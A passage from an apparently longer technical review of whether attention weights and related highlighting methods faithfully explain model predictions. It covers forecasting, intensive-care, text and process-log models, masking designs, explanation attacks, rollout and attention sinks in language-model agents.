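*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) tests a more specific reading of attention, using a model that forecasts Panama's electricity demand for the next 24 hours. The model converts the past week of demand into an image, which a vision transformer summarises as a single vector. That vector attends to 24 items, one for each hour of the coming day, which contain weather at three locations and calendar information such as holidays. If most of the weight falls on 3 p.m., a grid operator might conclude that the data for that hour explain when demand will peak.

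On the 31 days of January 2019, the forecast peak had a median error of 0 hours and was exactly right on 51.6% of days. The hour with the most attention had a median error of 5 hours and was never exactly right. The forecast peak was closer to the actual peak on 27 days, and the most-attended hour was closer on two.

Looking only at the hour with the most attention can be misleading when the weights are nearly equal, so Akamatsu and Yamanaka also added up the attention within an hour of the real peak. Equal weights would put 12.5% of the attention on those three hours. The model put 14.5% there, 1.16 times as much.

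The attention was far from random, though. Each day's pattern had a correlation of 0.83, on average, with the mean pattern for the month. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather with its average values, the attention became almost even across the day, so the pattern depended on the weather and not only on each hour's position.

Even a pattern this regular may not explain the peak, because the model uses one set of weights for all 24 forecasts. Suppose the model takes the shape of the day from last week's demand and uses the weather only to set the overall level. Last week's demand was 900 megawatts at 9 a.m., 1,200 at 2 p.m. and 1,000 at 7 p.m. If hot weather raises the whole forecast by 10%, the forecasts are 990, 1,320 and 1,100, and the peak stays at 2 p.m. The model could estimate the heat mainly from the 6 a.m. temperature, so its attention to that hour would change every forecast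 but not the time of the peak.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka have not shown that their model works this way, but one of their results is consistent with this. Repeating the demand from a week earlier gave the right peak hour on 51.6% of days, as often as the model did. Weather can also affect demand after a delay, so the most informative hour need not be the hour of highest demand.

They trained the model three times and compared the runs on 30 of the days. The most-attended hour missed the peak by a median of 4.5, 6 and 1 hours in the three runs, while the forecast's median error was 0 each time. Someone who had trained only the third model might have thought that attention located the peak fairly well. A large gap between the most-attended hour and the forecast peak was also a poor sign that the forecast was wrong, since the gap's correlation with the forecast's error was only 0.08.

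This is good evidence against reading the most-attended hour as the reason for the peak's timing, at least in this model. It comes from one month in one country, and it doesn't show whether the highlighted weather affected the forecast in other ways. To find out, a tester could replace the weather one hour at a time and record the change in all 24 forecasts.

### Removing the most-attended variables

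The most favourable recent result comes from *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026), which presents a model that predicts an intensive-care patient's next measurements, such as heart rate or blood oxygen. The model stores each measurement's latest value, its recent rate of change and the time since the last reading. It then uses attention across the measurements to compute two corrections, one from the latest values and one from the rates of change, and adds both to the last known value of the measurement it is predicting.

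To test the attention, Joshi and Hauskrecht set the weights of the three most-attended variables to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one. On a data set with 37 variables, this increased the mean squared error by 0.0417, about 18 times the model's normal error of 0.00226. Doing the same to the three least-attended variables changed the error by about 0.00001. Zeroing the most-attended variables raised the error for oxygen saturation from 0.0015 to 0.20, but raised the error for ALT, a liver enzyme, from 0.0025 to 0.0036.

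The predictions clearly depend on the large attention weights, but the comparison with the least-attended variables is an easy test. The loan case's formula for removing an event also applies here, and it contains the factor A / (1 − A), where A is the total weight removed. This factor is 3 if the top three variables hold 75% of the weight, and about 0.001 if the bottom three hold 0.1%. Removing the bottom three would therefore have almost no effect under nearly any ranking with weights this uneven. Joshi and Hauskrecht report no comparison with three randomly chosen variables or with equal weights, either of which would have been a harder test.

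The increase in error is also suspiciously large. The altered model's error, about 0.044, is four times that of the worst of the 13 other models tested on the same data. A model that had only lost three useful variables would probably do better. Rescaling may have produced weighted sums unlike any that occurred in training, a problem that also affects tests with incomplete inputs.

Since Joshi and Hauskrecht changed only the weights, their test also doesn't show what would happen if a measurement were different or missing. Each weight multiplies information from a single variable, as in RETAIN, so the link between weight and variable is closer than in most networks. But the last value of the measurement being predicted also goes straight into the output, so it can affect the prediction even with an attention weight of zero.

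The weights are also limited as explanations of a patient's condition because they don't depend on the values of the measurements. They depend on which measurement the model is predicting, which measurements it has been given and how long ago those were taken. Two patients who had the same tests at the same times would get the same weights, even if only one had a dangerous result.

In one of Joshi and Hauskrecht's examples, a patient's lactate rose from 16.96 to 22.42, and the model predicted 21.33. The largest weights were 0.22 on bicarbonate and 0.17 on lactate. Joshi and Hauskrecht explain these weights through the body's acid balance, which is plausible, but a patient with normal lactate and the same testing times would have had identical weights. Contributions also include the measured values, so they would distinguish the two patients.

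### Forecasters that barely need their attention

Highlights can't explain much if a model forecasts equally well without attention. Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, tested this by replacing the learned weights in several forecasting transformers with zeros or equal weights. With zeros, the attention layer outputs nothing. Equal weights still let the model combine information from different times or variables, without preferring any.

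On the hourly electricity-transformer data, one forecasting model had an error of 0.404 with learned attention, 0.392 with equal weights and 0.384 with attention set to zero. Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison on five data sets and four forecast lengths. Zero attention had the lower error in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other. Liang and colleagues print identical figures for two models, PatchTST and iTransformer, so it is unclear which one produced these results.

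PatchTST can forecast without attention because a skip connection carries each patch of the series around the attention layer to a final linear layer, which combines all the patches. That final layer can learn to give recent patches more weight than old ones, and a display of the attention weights would not show this.

Liang and colleagues also created a series of repeating events in which each event helps determine the next. PatchTST gave the events about as much attention as the stretches between them. It also often predicted the next event incorrectly, so its attention weights may have accurately shown that it had not learned to use the events. Low attention to an obvious event is therefore a reason to doubt the forecast as well as the explanation.

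Attention matters more in some other models. Lag-Llama and Timer are general-purpose forecasters trained on large collections of time series. The table gives their errors, which are comparable only within a row because the measures differ between rows.

| Model and data | Learned attention | Equal weights | Attention set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag-Llama, exchange rates | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.059 |
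| Lag-Llama, solar power | 0.381 | 0.489 | 0.387 |
| Timer, electricity | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.154 |
| Timer, road traffic | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.394 |

On exchange rates, removing the attention nearly quadruples Lag-Llama's error, but using equal weights instead avoids most of that increase. Timer behaves similarly. These models need attention to combine information from different times, but they gain much less from weighting some times more than others, and a highlight shows only those differences in weight. On solar power, equal weights increase the error, while removing attention barely changes it. A builder should therefore try both replacements before deciding that a model's learned weights are worth showing.

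CVTA seems to depend on its attention. When Joshi and Hauskrecht gave the same stored information to an ordinary feed-forward network, their lowest error on the intensive-care data was 0.00269, about 19% higher than with attention. This makes CVTA's attention weights a better candidate for an explanation than those of a forecaster that improves when attention is removed.

### Attention beside other methods, and on exchange rates

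Exchange rates are the only financial series in these experiments. They also appear in *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026), in which three NVIDIA researchers compare their own explanation method with others. The researchers used MOMENT, another general-purpose forecaster, to predict 72 steps ahead, and each method ranked the last 128 time points.

For each forecast step, the test replaced the time points each method ranked highest with the average of the data set. A method passed a step if this changed the forecast by more than a minimum amount and clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked points did. The table gives the percentage of steps each method passed. Integrated gradients adds up the output's gradients as the input changes from a neutral value to its real one, and TimeSHAP is a version of SHAP for sequences.

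| Data set | Random ranking | Attention | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | The researchers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Flu-like illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

Attention did well only on the weather data. On exchange rates and illness, it did slightly worse than random rankings. On exchange rates, removing the least-attended time points changed the forecast more than removing the most-attended ones. Attention took under a tenth of a second, while integrated gradients took between 52 and 259 seconds. That speed is useful in a live system, but on exchange rates a random ranking would have been faster and at least as faithful.

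These results are preliminary, and the researchers do not describe how they extracted the attention weights. The long-run average is also a poor replacement value for exchange rates, which can stay far from it for years. If a currency trades at 1.30 and its average is 1.10, replacing the last ten days with the average creates a sudden drop that never happened. The model may react strongly to this drop, which would favour any method that ranks recent days highest.

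The better-scoring methods are not always reliable either. Akamatsu and Yamanaka summarise an earlier study by Ismail and colleagues, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), as showing that methods which identify important parts of images can fail to find the informative times and variables in a multivariate series.

A direct check is often feasible. Zheng and colleagues replaced one block of 12 time points at a time, in a single variable, and reran their model after each replacement. This took 56 runs for seven variables and 168 for 21. They then ranked the blocks by how much the forecast changed, and these rankings scored between 0.64 and 0.82.

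The results for electricity and weather may not apply to share prices or volatility. Electricity demand follows a daily pattern, so a model can often use noon yesterday in place of noon the day before, and removing either may change the forecast little. A market panic may have no similar day to replace it. Attention could identify the day of a panic more reliably than it identifies one hour among many similar ones, but none of these experiments tested that.

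## Training a model to predict only from what it highlights

Attention weights often fail as explanations because information reaches the output by routes the weights don't control. A designer can close those routes by putting a mask in front of the predictor, so that it receives only the highlighted inputs. If the mask passes three of the twelve events in a loan case, the contents of the other nine can affect the prediction only by influencing which three it passes.

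### Selectors and predictors

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early model of this kind for text. A selector network reads the whole text and computes the probability of keeping each word. The software draws a mask from these probabilities, and a second network, the predictor, reads only the words that remain. Nobody marks the right words in advance. The two networks learn together by minimising

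cost = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where ŷ is the prediction from the kept words, y is the correct answer, and zₜ is 1 if the mask keeps word t and 0 if not. The λ₁ term charges for every kept word, and the λ₂ term charges for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours whole phrases. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a text cost 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while three scattered words cost 3λ₁ + 6λ₂.

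A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the selector usually leaves the mask unchanged. Lei and colleagues therefore draw several masks for each text and adjust the selector's parameters θ using the average of cost(z) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ. This shifts probability from masks with a high cost(z) to masks with a low one.

In a test on beer reviews, the model predicted separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the selector kept were in the sentences people had marked for that aspect, compared with 80.6% for an attention model that highlighted about as much text. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. This agreement is evidence that the highlights are plausible, but the claim that they are faithful rests on the model's design, in which the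 prediction uses only the highlighted words.

Jain and Wallace later worked with Wiegreffe and Pinter, their opponents in the dispute over attention, on a simpler version. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), they train an ordinary classifier, score the words by its attention or gradients, cut out the highest-scoring snippet, and train a second classifier on the snippets. The attention weights don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the second one makes the prediction using only the snippet. A bank could do the same with events, using attention to select three and a separate model to decide from those three.

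The clerk would then know what the second model read, but not why the first one chose those events.

### Answers hidden in the choice of inputs

Suppose a selector reads a whole loan file and determines whether the bank should approve the loan. It could then pass on only a change of address if the bank should refuse, and only the registration if it should approve. The predictor can learn this code and ignore what the events contain. Its decisions would be accurate and the highlights short, but the clerk would see a change of address as the reason for a refusal.

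In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, an existing method that learns a selector and predictor jointly, to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel. It was right 96.0% of the time, although no single pixel can identify a digit that reliably. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose.

They also proved that the training objective favours such codes. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many inputs as classes, and each additional selected input is penalised, the best solution selects at most one input. Larger highlights allow more elaborate codes. For example, three events can be chosen from twelve in 220 ways, enough to represent a decision and several levels of confidence.

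Highlights can also omit an input that determines which other inputs matter. For example, a bank might judge employed applicants by their payslips and self-employed applicants by their accounts. The selector can use the employment type to choose which document to pass on, and the predictor can infer the employment type from the document it receives. Employment type then affects every decision but is never highlighted. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example, in which a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative.

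The usual sufficiency test cannot detect a code, because the predictor does reproduce its prediction when it receives only the highlighted input. Training a new predictor on the masked inputs doesn't help, since it can learn the same code.

EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on random masks that keep each input with probability one half. Random masks carry no information about the answer, so the evaluator has to learn from the input values themselves. If a model is 96% accurate from one pixel but the evaluator, given the same pixel, does little better than guessing, the model's accuracy came from encoding the answer in the choice of pixel. A companion method, REAL-X, trains the selector against a predictor trained this way, which removes the reward for encoding answers.

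*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* trains the two classifiers separately, which also prevents them from jointly learning a code. But the second classifier still trains on selected snippets, so it could learn any pattern in the first one's selections. An evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs is therefore worth adding to this design too.

### IB-Forecast: a forecast from the open patches

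Zheng and colleagues applied the idea to forecasting in IB-Forecast, the rival model in their tests of the Temporal Fusion Transformer. It makes a forecast in four stages:

1. It standardises each variable by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the input window, then subtracts a learned seasonal profile Q, such as the usual daily curve. What remains is the deviation, D = (X − μ)/σ − Q.
2. It cuts the deviations into patches of 12 time points. A small transformer reads all the patches and computes the probability of opening each one.
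3. At prediction time, it opens every patch with a probability above one half and sets the others to zero.
4. A readout network forecasts the future deviations D̂ from the open patches alone. The model then restores the season, scale and level to get Ŷ = σ(D̂ + Q′) + μ, where Q′ is the seasonal profile for the forecast period.

With 96 past hours and seven variables, there are 56 patches. If the patch for Tuesday morning's electricity load is closed, the readout treats that morning's load as normal for the time of day and the current level.

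Training minimises

L = ‖Ŷ − Y‖² + β Σ KL(p ‖ π) + λ_b(p̄ − ρ)² + λ_tv Σ|mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ|

where Y is the actual future. The KL term penalises each patch's opening probability p for moving away from a preset value π, so a patch has to improve the forecast to justify the difference. The λ_b term pulls the average probability p̄ towards the user's budget ρ. The last term encourages neighbouring patches to open together, much like the charge for scattered words in Lei and colleagues' model. During training, random noise affects which patches open. The forward calculation uses a strict 0 or 1, while the gradient calculation substitutes a smooth curve.

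The budget is a target that the model can exceed. With a budget of 20%, it opened 20.4% of the patches on the weather data and fewer on the other two data sets.

| Data set | Patches open | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Score | Random highlight's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer, hourly | 13.9% | 1.019 | 0.069 | 0.950 | −0.682 |
| Electricity transformer, every 15 minutes | 16.8% | 1.056 | 0.133 | 0.923 | −0.547 |
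| Weather | 20.4% | 0.925 | 0.077 | 0.848 | −0.591 |

These scores are far above those of the Temporal Fusion Transformer, two of which were negative. They are also 0.13 to 0.29 higher than the scores from replacing one patch at a time in the same model, and the mask takes no extra runs to compute.

If the same patches stayed open throughout the test, comprehensiveness would be exactly 1 and sufficiency exactly 0, because closed patches contribute nothing to the readout. The scores differ slightly from these values, so some patches must open or close when the gate network processes the altered window. The forecast therefore depends slightly on the contents of closed patches, because they affect which patches the gate network opens.

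### What the mask costs in accuracy

IB-Forecast had an average squared error of 0.344 over five data sets, compared with 0.343 for TQNet, the best conventional forecaster in the comparison, and 0.358 for PatchDecomp, the next-best interpretable one. However, Zheng and colleagues specify the 20% budget only for their explanation tests, so these errors may come from models with looser limits. In a separate experiment that varied the budget, reading only 13% to 20% of the input raised the squared error by at most 3.5% and the absolute error by about 6%.

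IB-Forecast did worse than other models on some data. On road traffic from 862 sensors, its error was 9% higher than TQNet's. The gap was larger on artificial series where a short pulse carries nearly all the useful information. On those, PatchDecomp, which can read the whole window, had about half of IB-Forecast's error.

The strict 0 or 1 matters much more for the explanation than for the forecast. When Zheng and colleagues let patches open partway on the hourly data, the squared error fell slightly, from 0.388 to 0.378, but the faithfulness score dropped from 0.96 to 0.62. A patch that is 2% open still lets through 2% of its deviation, and the readout can compensate with a large coefficient, which multiplying by exactly zero prevents. Pruthi and colleagues' models compensated in the same way, by enlarging the vectors of words with tiny attention weights.

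### Level, scale and season stay outside the mask

The mask applies only to the deviations. The forecast always uses the level, scale and seasonal profile, and the software computes the level and scale from every value in the window, including those in closed patches.

Suppose the electricity load in a 96-hour window is 100 for 84 hours and 180 for the other 12, which form one closed patch. The mean is 110. If the seasonal profile is flat and every other patch is closed too, the readout may forecast no deviation, and the model then predicts a load of 110 for every future hour. The 12 unusual hours raised the forecast by 10 without appearing in the highlight. The scores above don't include this effect because the test holds the level and scale fixed.

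Zheng and colleagues disclose this limit and describe their explanation as faithful once the level, scale and season are given. The same distinction should appear on screen, so that an analyst who sees three highlighted patches beside a forecast of 112 also sees that 110 came from the window's average and only 2 from those patches. A share price usually stays close to its recent level, so the highlighted patches may account for only a small part of its forecast.

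The mask could also encode information, since the gate network receives all the deviations as input. The network might detect a warning sign in one patch, leave that patch closed, and open another whose contents push the forecast in the right direction. An evaluator trained on random masks would help show whether this happens. The mask did well on Zheng and colleagues' artificial series, which is somewhat reassuring, although it tended to open extra patches around each event.

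However, those results depended heavily on β. In the series with a pulse and its noisy copy, a β of 0.1 made the mask rank a point in the pulse above other points 85% to 88% of the time. With a β of 0.02, it did so only 9% to 36% of the time, which means that it favored the copy. Zheng and colleagues used 0.02 on the electricity transformer and weather data, where nobody knows which inputs are copies. The best value may differ between data sets, so a builder who cares about distinguishing a cause from its copy should test several.

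### A second pass for next-activity prediction

In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) applied an LSTM with no attention layer to event logs. The model predicts the next activity and its time, and a third output scores every input value between 0 and 1. The values that score at least 0.5 form the highlight.

During training, the software then makes a second pass. It keeps the highlighted values, replaces the rest with random ones, and runs the altered case through the same network. The loss is

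L = CE(f(x), a) + MAE(t̂, t) + λ·CE(f(z), â) + ξ·‖e(x)‖₁

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right class a low probability. Here it compares the prediction f(x) with a, the activity that came next. MAE is the mean absolute error in the predicted time. The λ term penalises the altered case z if it doesn't lead to â, the activity the model predicted from the full case. The ξ term adds up the explanation output e(x), which keeps the highlight short.

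Bassan and colleagues compared the highlights with those of Anchors, a post-hoc method that searches for a small set of inputs that determines the prediction. They verified each highlight by replacing the other values at random and checking that the prediction stayed the same. Where the table gives two figures, the first comes from a search over all their values of ξ and the second from a search over only small values, which allow longer highlights.

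| Log | Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | Accuracy, self-explaining | Highlights verified, self-explaining | Highlights verified, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 66.9% | 79.9%, 73.0% | 41%, 74% | 16% |
| Loan applications | 77.9% | 77.1%, 77.1% | 64%, 64% | 4% |
| IT incidents | 69.2% | 70.9%, 68.9% | 48%, 61% | 2% |
| Loan offers | 75.5% | 71.8%, 71.4% | 67%, 81% | 9% |

Accuracy changed little on two logs, fell by about four points on the loan-offer log, and rose by 13 points on the help-desk log. That gain is hard to attribute to the explanations because Bassan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for their own model but appear to have used a fixed one for the ordinary LSTM.

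The self-explaining model produced a highlight in 0.4 to 5 milliseconds, while Anchors took 18 to 291 seconds on average. Anchors often reached its ten-minute limit without finding a highlight, which explains some of its low figures. On the IT incidents, it found highlights for only 4% of the predictions, but 52% of those highlights passed the check. Anchors also had to explain a network that had never trained on partly random cases, so the comparison favours the self-explaining model. A comparison with random highlights of the same size would be useful, because a model that predicts one common activity most of the time will often keep its prediction whatever the software replaces.

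The highlights can be hard to use. On the loan applications, they averaged 103 values. This count always includes the events' position numbers, which Bassan and colleagues keep fixed so that the events stay in order. On the help-desk log, where the longest case has 15 events, the average highlight in the full search had 16 values, so it may have contained little besides position numbers.

Between 19% and 59% of the highlights fail the check, depending on the log and the setting. They can fail because the prediction shown on the screen comes from the first pass, which reads the whole case. Training encourages the highlight to be sufficient for the prediction, but nothing forces the prediction to depend on the highlight alone.

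A live system could repeat the check for every prediction. If it runs the case with 20 different sets of replacement values and the predicted activity changes in eight of them, it should withhold the highlight or label it unverified. Twenty passes through a network this small would take a fraction of a second.

### The same method on images and text

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, describe the general method behind the process model. They argue for training the network to explain its own predictions because finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs afterwards is extremely hard. Even when the other inputs have fixed replacement values, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

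The second pass can replace the remaining inputs with a fixed value or random values, or make the small changes to them that are most likely to alter the prediction. The choice determines what a verified highlight means. Small changes leave most of the evidence in place, so passing that check doesn't show that the model could make the same prediction from the highlight alone.

The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training. It lowered accuracy by less than one point on two text tasks, but by 4.7 points on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. On the text tasks, over 95% of the highlights passed the check, but they covered 29% to 54% of the words, and a reader would learn little from highlights that cover half the text.

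On handwritten digits, the highlights contained an average of 0.65% of the pixels, or about five out of 784. Yet the prediction stayed the same for 99% of the images when random values replaced all the other pixels. Five pixels surrounded by noise should reveal little about a digit, so the network may have learned to recognise which pixels it had kept, as in Jethani and colleagues' example. A high pass rate is therefore more convincing when a random-mask evaluator can also make the prediction from the same highlight.

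### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

A self-explaining network can also be vulnerable to small changes in its input. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which multiplies concepts h(x) by coefficients θ(x). That network's stability penalty keeps the coefficients steady, but nothing keeps the learned concepts steady.

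They took an image of a 9 and searched for small pixel changes that would make its concepts resemble those of a 2 while the network still predicted 9. The search minimised

‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖ + λ·(classification loss for "9")

where x* is the altered image and xₜ is the image of the 2. Across the test set, the attack brought the concepts of altered images closer to those of a different digit than two ordinary images of the same digit usually are. The coefficients hardly changed.

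They had similar success against PrototypeDL, a network that explains its predictions by comparing the input with learned example images. After the attack, the network still classified one image as a 2, but the nearest example was a 0. PrototypeDL's coefficients are constants, so it scores perfectly on the formal stability measure that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use. That measure compares changes in the coefficients with changes in the concepts, so it does not detect an attack on the concepts themselves.

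These explanations may still describe the calculation correctly, since the network did use the altered concepts. They mislead because a person looking at a 9 is shown concepts that belong to a 2. Using raw inputs such as income or time since the last event avoids this weakness, because a small change in income changes the explanation's income value only slightly.

Masks have a similar weakness at their threshold. If a patch has an opening probability of 0.51, a slight change in the data can lower that to 0.49 and remove the patch from the highlight. The prediction may barely change if other patches contain the same information. Testers can check for this by adding realistic noise to the input and recording how often the highlight changes while the prediction does not.

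### Adjusting attention instead of masking inputs

Milder remedies keep attention and train it to be more informative. Tutek and Šnajder's distance penalty ties each hidden state to its own word, and Mohankumar and colleagues train the states to differ from one another. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, add a score for each word that ignores its context:

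c = Σᵢ hᵢ αᵢ sᵢ

Here hᵢ is the hidden state, αᵢ is the attention weight and sᵢ is the word's own score, which is the same wherever the word appears. In an event log, "missed payment" would have the same score in every case. This score is meant to make the weighted sum depend more on the word itself and less on information from its neighbours.

The researchers tested three versions on five text data sets and five kinds of network, and accuracy changed little. The results below are for the simplest version, using Bahdanau and colleagues' attention function. For these results, the researchers removed words from the text itself, in order of importance, until the predicted class changed.

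| Ranking | Share of words removed before the class changed | Class changed after removing only the top word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, ordinary model | 44% | 8.4% |
| Attention, with word scores | 39% | 7.3% |
| Attention × gradient, ordinary model | 32% | 11.7% |
| Attention × gradient, with word scores | 17% | 14.0% |

Ranking by attention multiplied by its gradient improved on both tests. Ranking by the raw weights improved only slightly on one and got worse on the other, perhaps because each state now has two multipliers and the attention weight is only one of them. So a builder who adds word scores but still displays the raw weights would gain little.

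Adding a penalty or a word score makes attention a better guide to the prediction on average. The model can still use an input with a low attention weight, so the tester has to check the finished model.

### Choosing a design

A strict mask suits forecasts with a regular pattern, where the analyst mainly wants to know which departures from that pattern mattered. It also suits audits, because the reviewer can inspect everything the readout received. However, the model ignores most of the window's detail, and the mask may exclude a rare but important event.

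Predicting only from highlights may be unacceptable for a loan refusal, since an applicant could reasonably object if the model had discarded one of their documents before deciding. Bassan and colleagues' second pass lets the model read the whole file and allows the software to reject a bad highlight. It is a good choice if the bank is willing to show some predictions without an explanation.

Adjusted attention is the easiest option for a team that already has an attention model and cannot redesign it. The team can retrain with a penalty or word scores, multiply the attention weights by their gradients, and keep the change only if the highlights do better in removal tests. RETAIN's signed contributions are also useful when the clerk needs to know whether an event counted for or against an outcome, which a mask doesn't show.

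In a task with several steps, a mask limits the available inputs only at the step where it is applied. In the earlier guarantor example, the mask at the final step could hide the credit score even though the score had led to the guarantor request. To limit what the whole run can use, the designer has to apply a mask at every step and record which inputs each one let through.

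## Attention in language-model agents that operate software

A next-activity model outputs a label such as "request payslip", and other software carries out that step. A language-model agent both chooses the step and carries it out. It reads a screenshot of the bank's loan system, chooses a button or field, and clicks or types there as an employee would.

*Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for an agent that operates a graphical user interface (GUI), a screen of windows and buttons. At every step, the agent receives the goal, the latest screenshot and a history of its earlier actions. It then writes a thought, a description of its next action, and code that operates the mouse or keyboard, waits, or ends the task.

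These agents have improved quickly. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), the developers of several leading models report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer tasks. Researchers have since built tests of longer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) checks whether an agent brings the computer to the right state at the end of a long workflow, while *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) evaluates the finished office document. Agents in OmegaUse-OfficeVal can click, run scripts or do both, so highlighting the part of the screen behind each click won't explain every step.

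### Too many weights, and many on the wrong items

RETAIN computes one attention weight per event, whereas a language model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Writing a 20-token click command therefore produces 20,480 sets, which a display has to merge. The vectors in later layers also mix information from many positions, as Brunner and colleagues found in BERT, so labeling each weight with a single token becomes less accurate with depth.

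Large language models put much of their attention on items that carry little information, which researchers call attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes sinks on weakly informative image patches in vision models, so a heatmap of a loan screen might highlight an empty margin.

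The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one even when nothing in the sequence is relevant to a head. For example, if a head gives three documents scores of −3, −4 and −4, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Adding an opening token with a score of 0 lets the head put 0.92 of the weight on that token and only about 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02 on the documents.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal to add a constant to the softmax denominator instead. In this example, adding 1 gives the documents the same small weights without a sink. Most builders, however, have to use a model that someone else trained. They can filter out the sinks before displaying attention, as *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends. The software should then leave the remaining weights as they are, because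 rescaling them to sum to one would bring back the 0.58 and make the first document look decisive.

A sink sometimes affects how the model works. *Garbage Attention* reports that removing the opening token can seriously harm a model that has learned to rely on it, and *BOS Summary* mentions recent work arguing that the sink holds information about the whole input. Hiding the sink from a clerk is reasonable, but an engineer shouldn't assume that it has no effect.

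Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector automatically reduces the share of many sinks. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* found that BERT gives its separator token large weights but small vectors, with a correlation of −0.69 between the two, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. The multiplication therefore shrinks the separator's share while other words keep most of theirs. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors, a pattern that doesn't appear in the attention weights alone. However, the calculation covers only one layer at a time.

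### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced rollout, which traces attention back to the input by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2 of all the layers, where A is a layer's attention weights averaged over its heads. The formula uses A + I because a layer that receives vectors V outputs roughly V + AV, or (A + I)V. Halving makes each row sum to one again.

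Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between those changes and the attention traced back from each layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
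|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

At the last layer, rollout is much better than the raw weights. But the first layer's raw weights do almost as well as rollout, probably because they still multiply vectors for single words. Rollout also improved only slightly on raw attention for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews, where its correlation with gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

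Agents usually run on a different kind of transformer, a decoder, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the input. For example, suppose each position in a three-token sequence divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After two layers, the rollout shares for the third position are 0.32 for the first token, 0.24 for the second and 0.44 for the third. After 32 layers, the first token has over 99.9%, even though attention was divided equally in every layer. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for how many positions each token can see before using rollout on a decoder.

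Recent results on a decoder are poor. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They measured the probability of the correct next word after removing the top-ranked words, and again after keeping only those words. The scores below combine both tests, and higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
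|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Simple averaging beat rollout on all three tasks, and rollout did worse than chance on facts. The best-performing method was the researchers' own. Their test replaced removed words with zero vectors, which can give a model inputs very different from anything it saw in training. But they tested rollout and simple averaging the same way, so there is little reason to prefer rollout for a model of this kind.

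Rollout has two other limitations. It describes only what moves through attention, not how the hidden states change, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes clear. It also gives the same map whichever output the user asks about, a limitation that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. If an agent gives "Approve" a probability of 0.51 and "Refuse" 0.49, the user gets the same map for both.

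### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation, the method behind XNAP, can produce a separate signed map for "Refuse". Attention makes the calculation harder because it multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the input. Ali and colleagues hold the weight constant and pass all the relevance to the value. A later method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the weight and the value.

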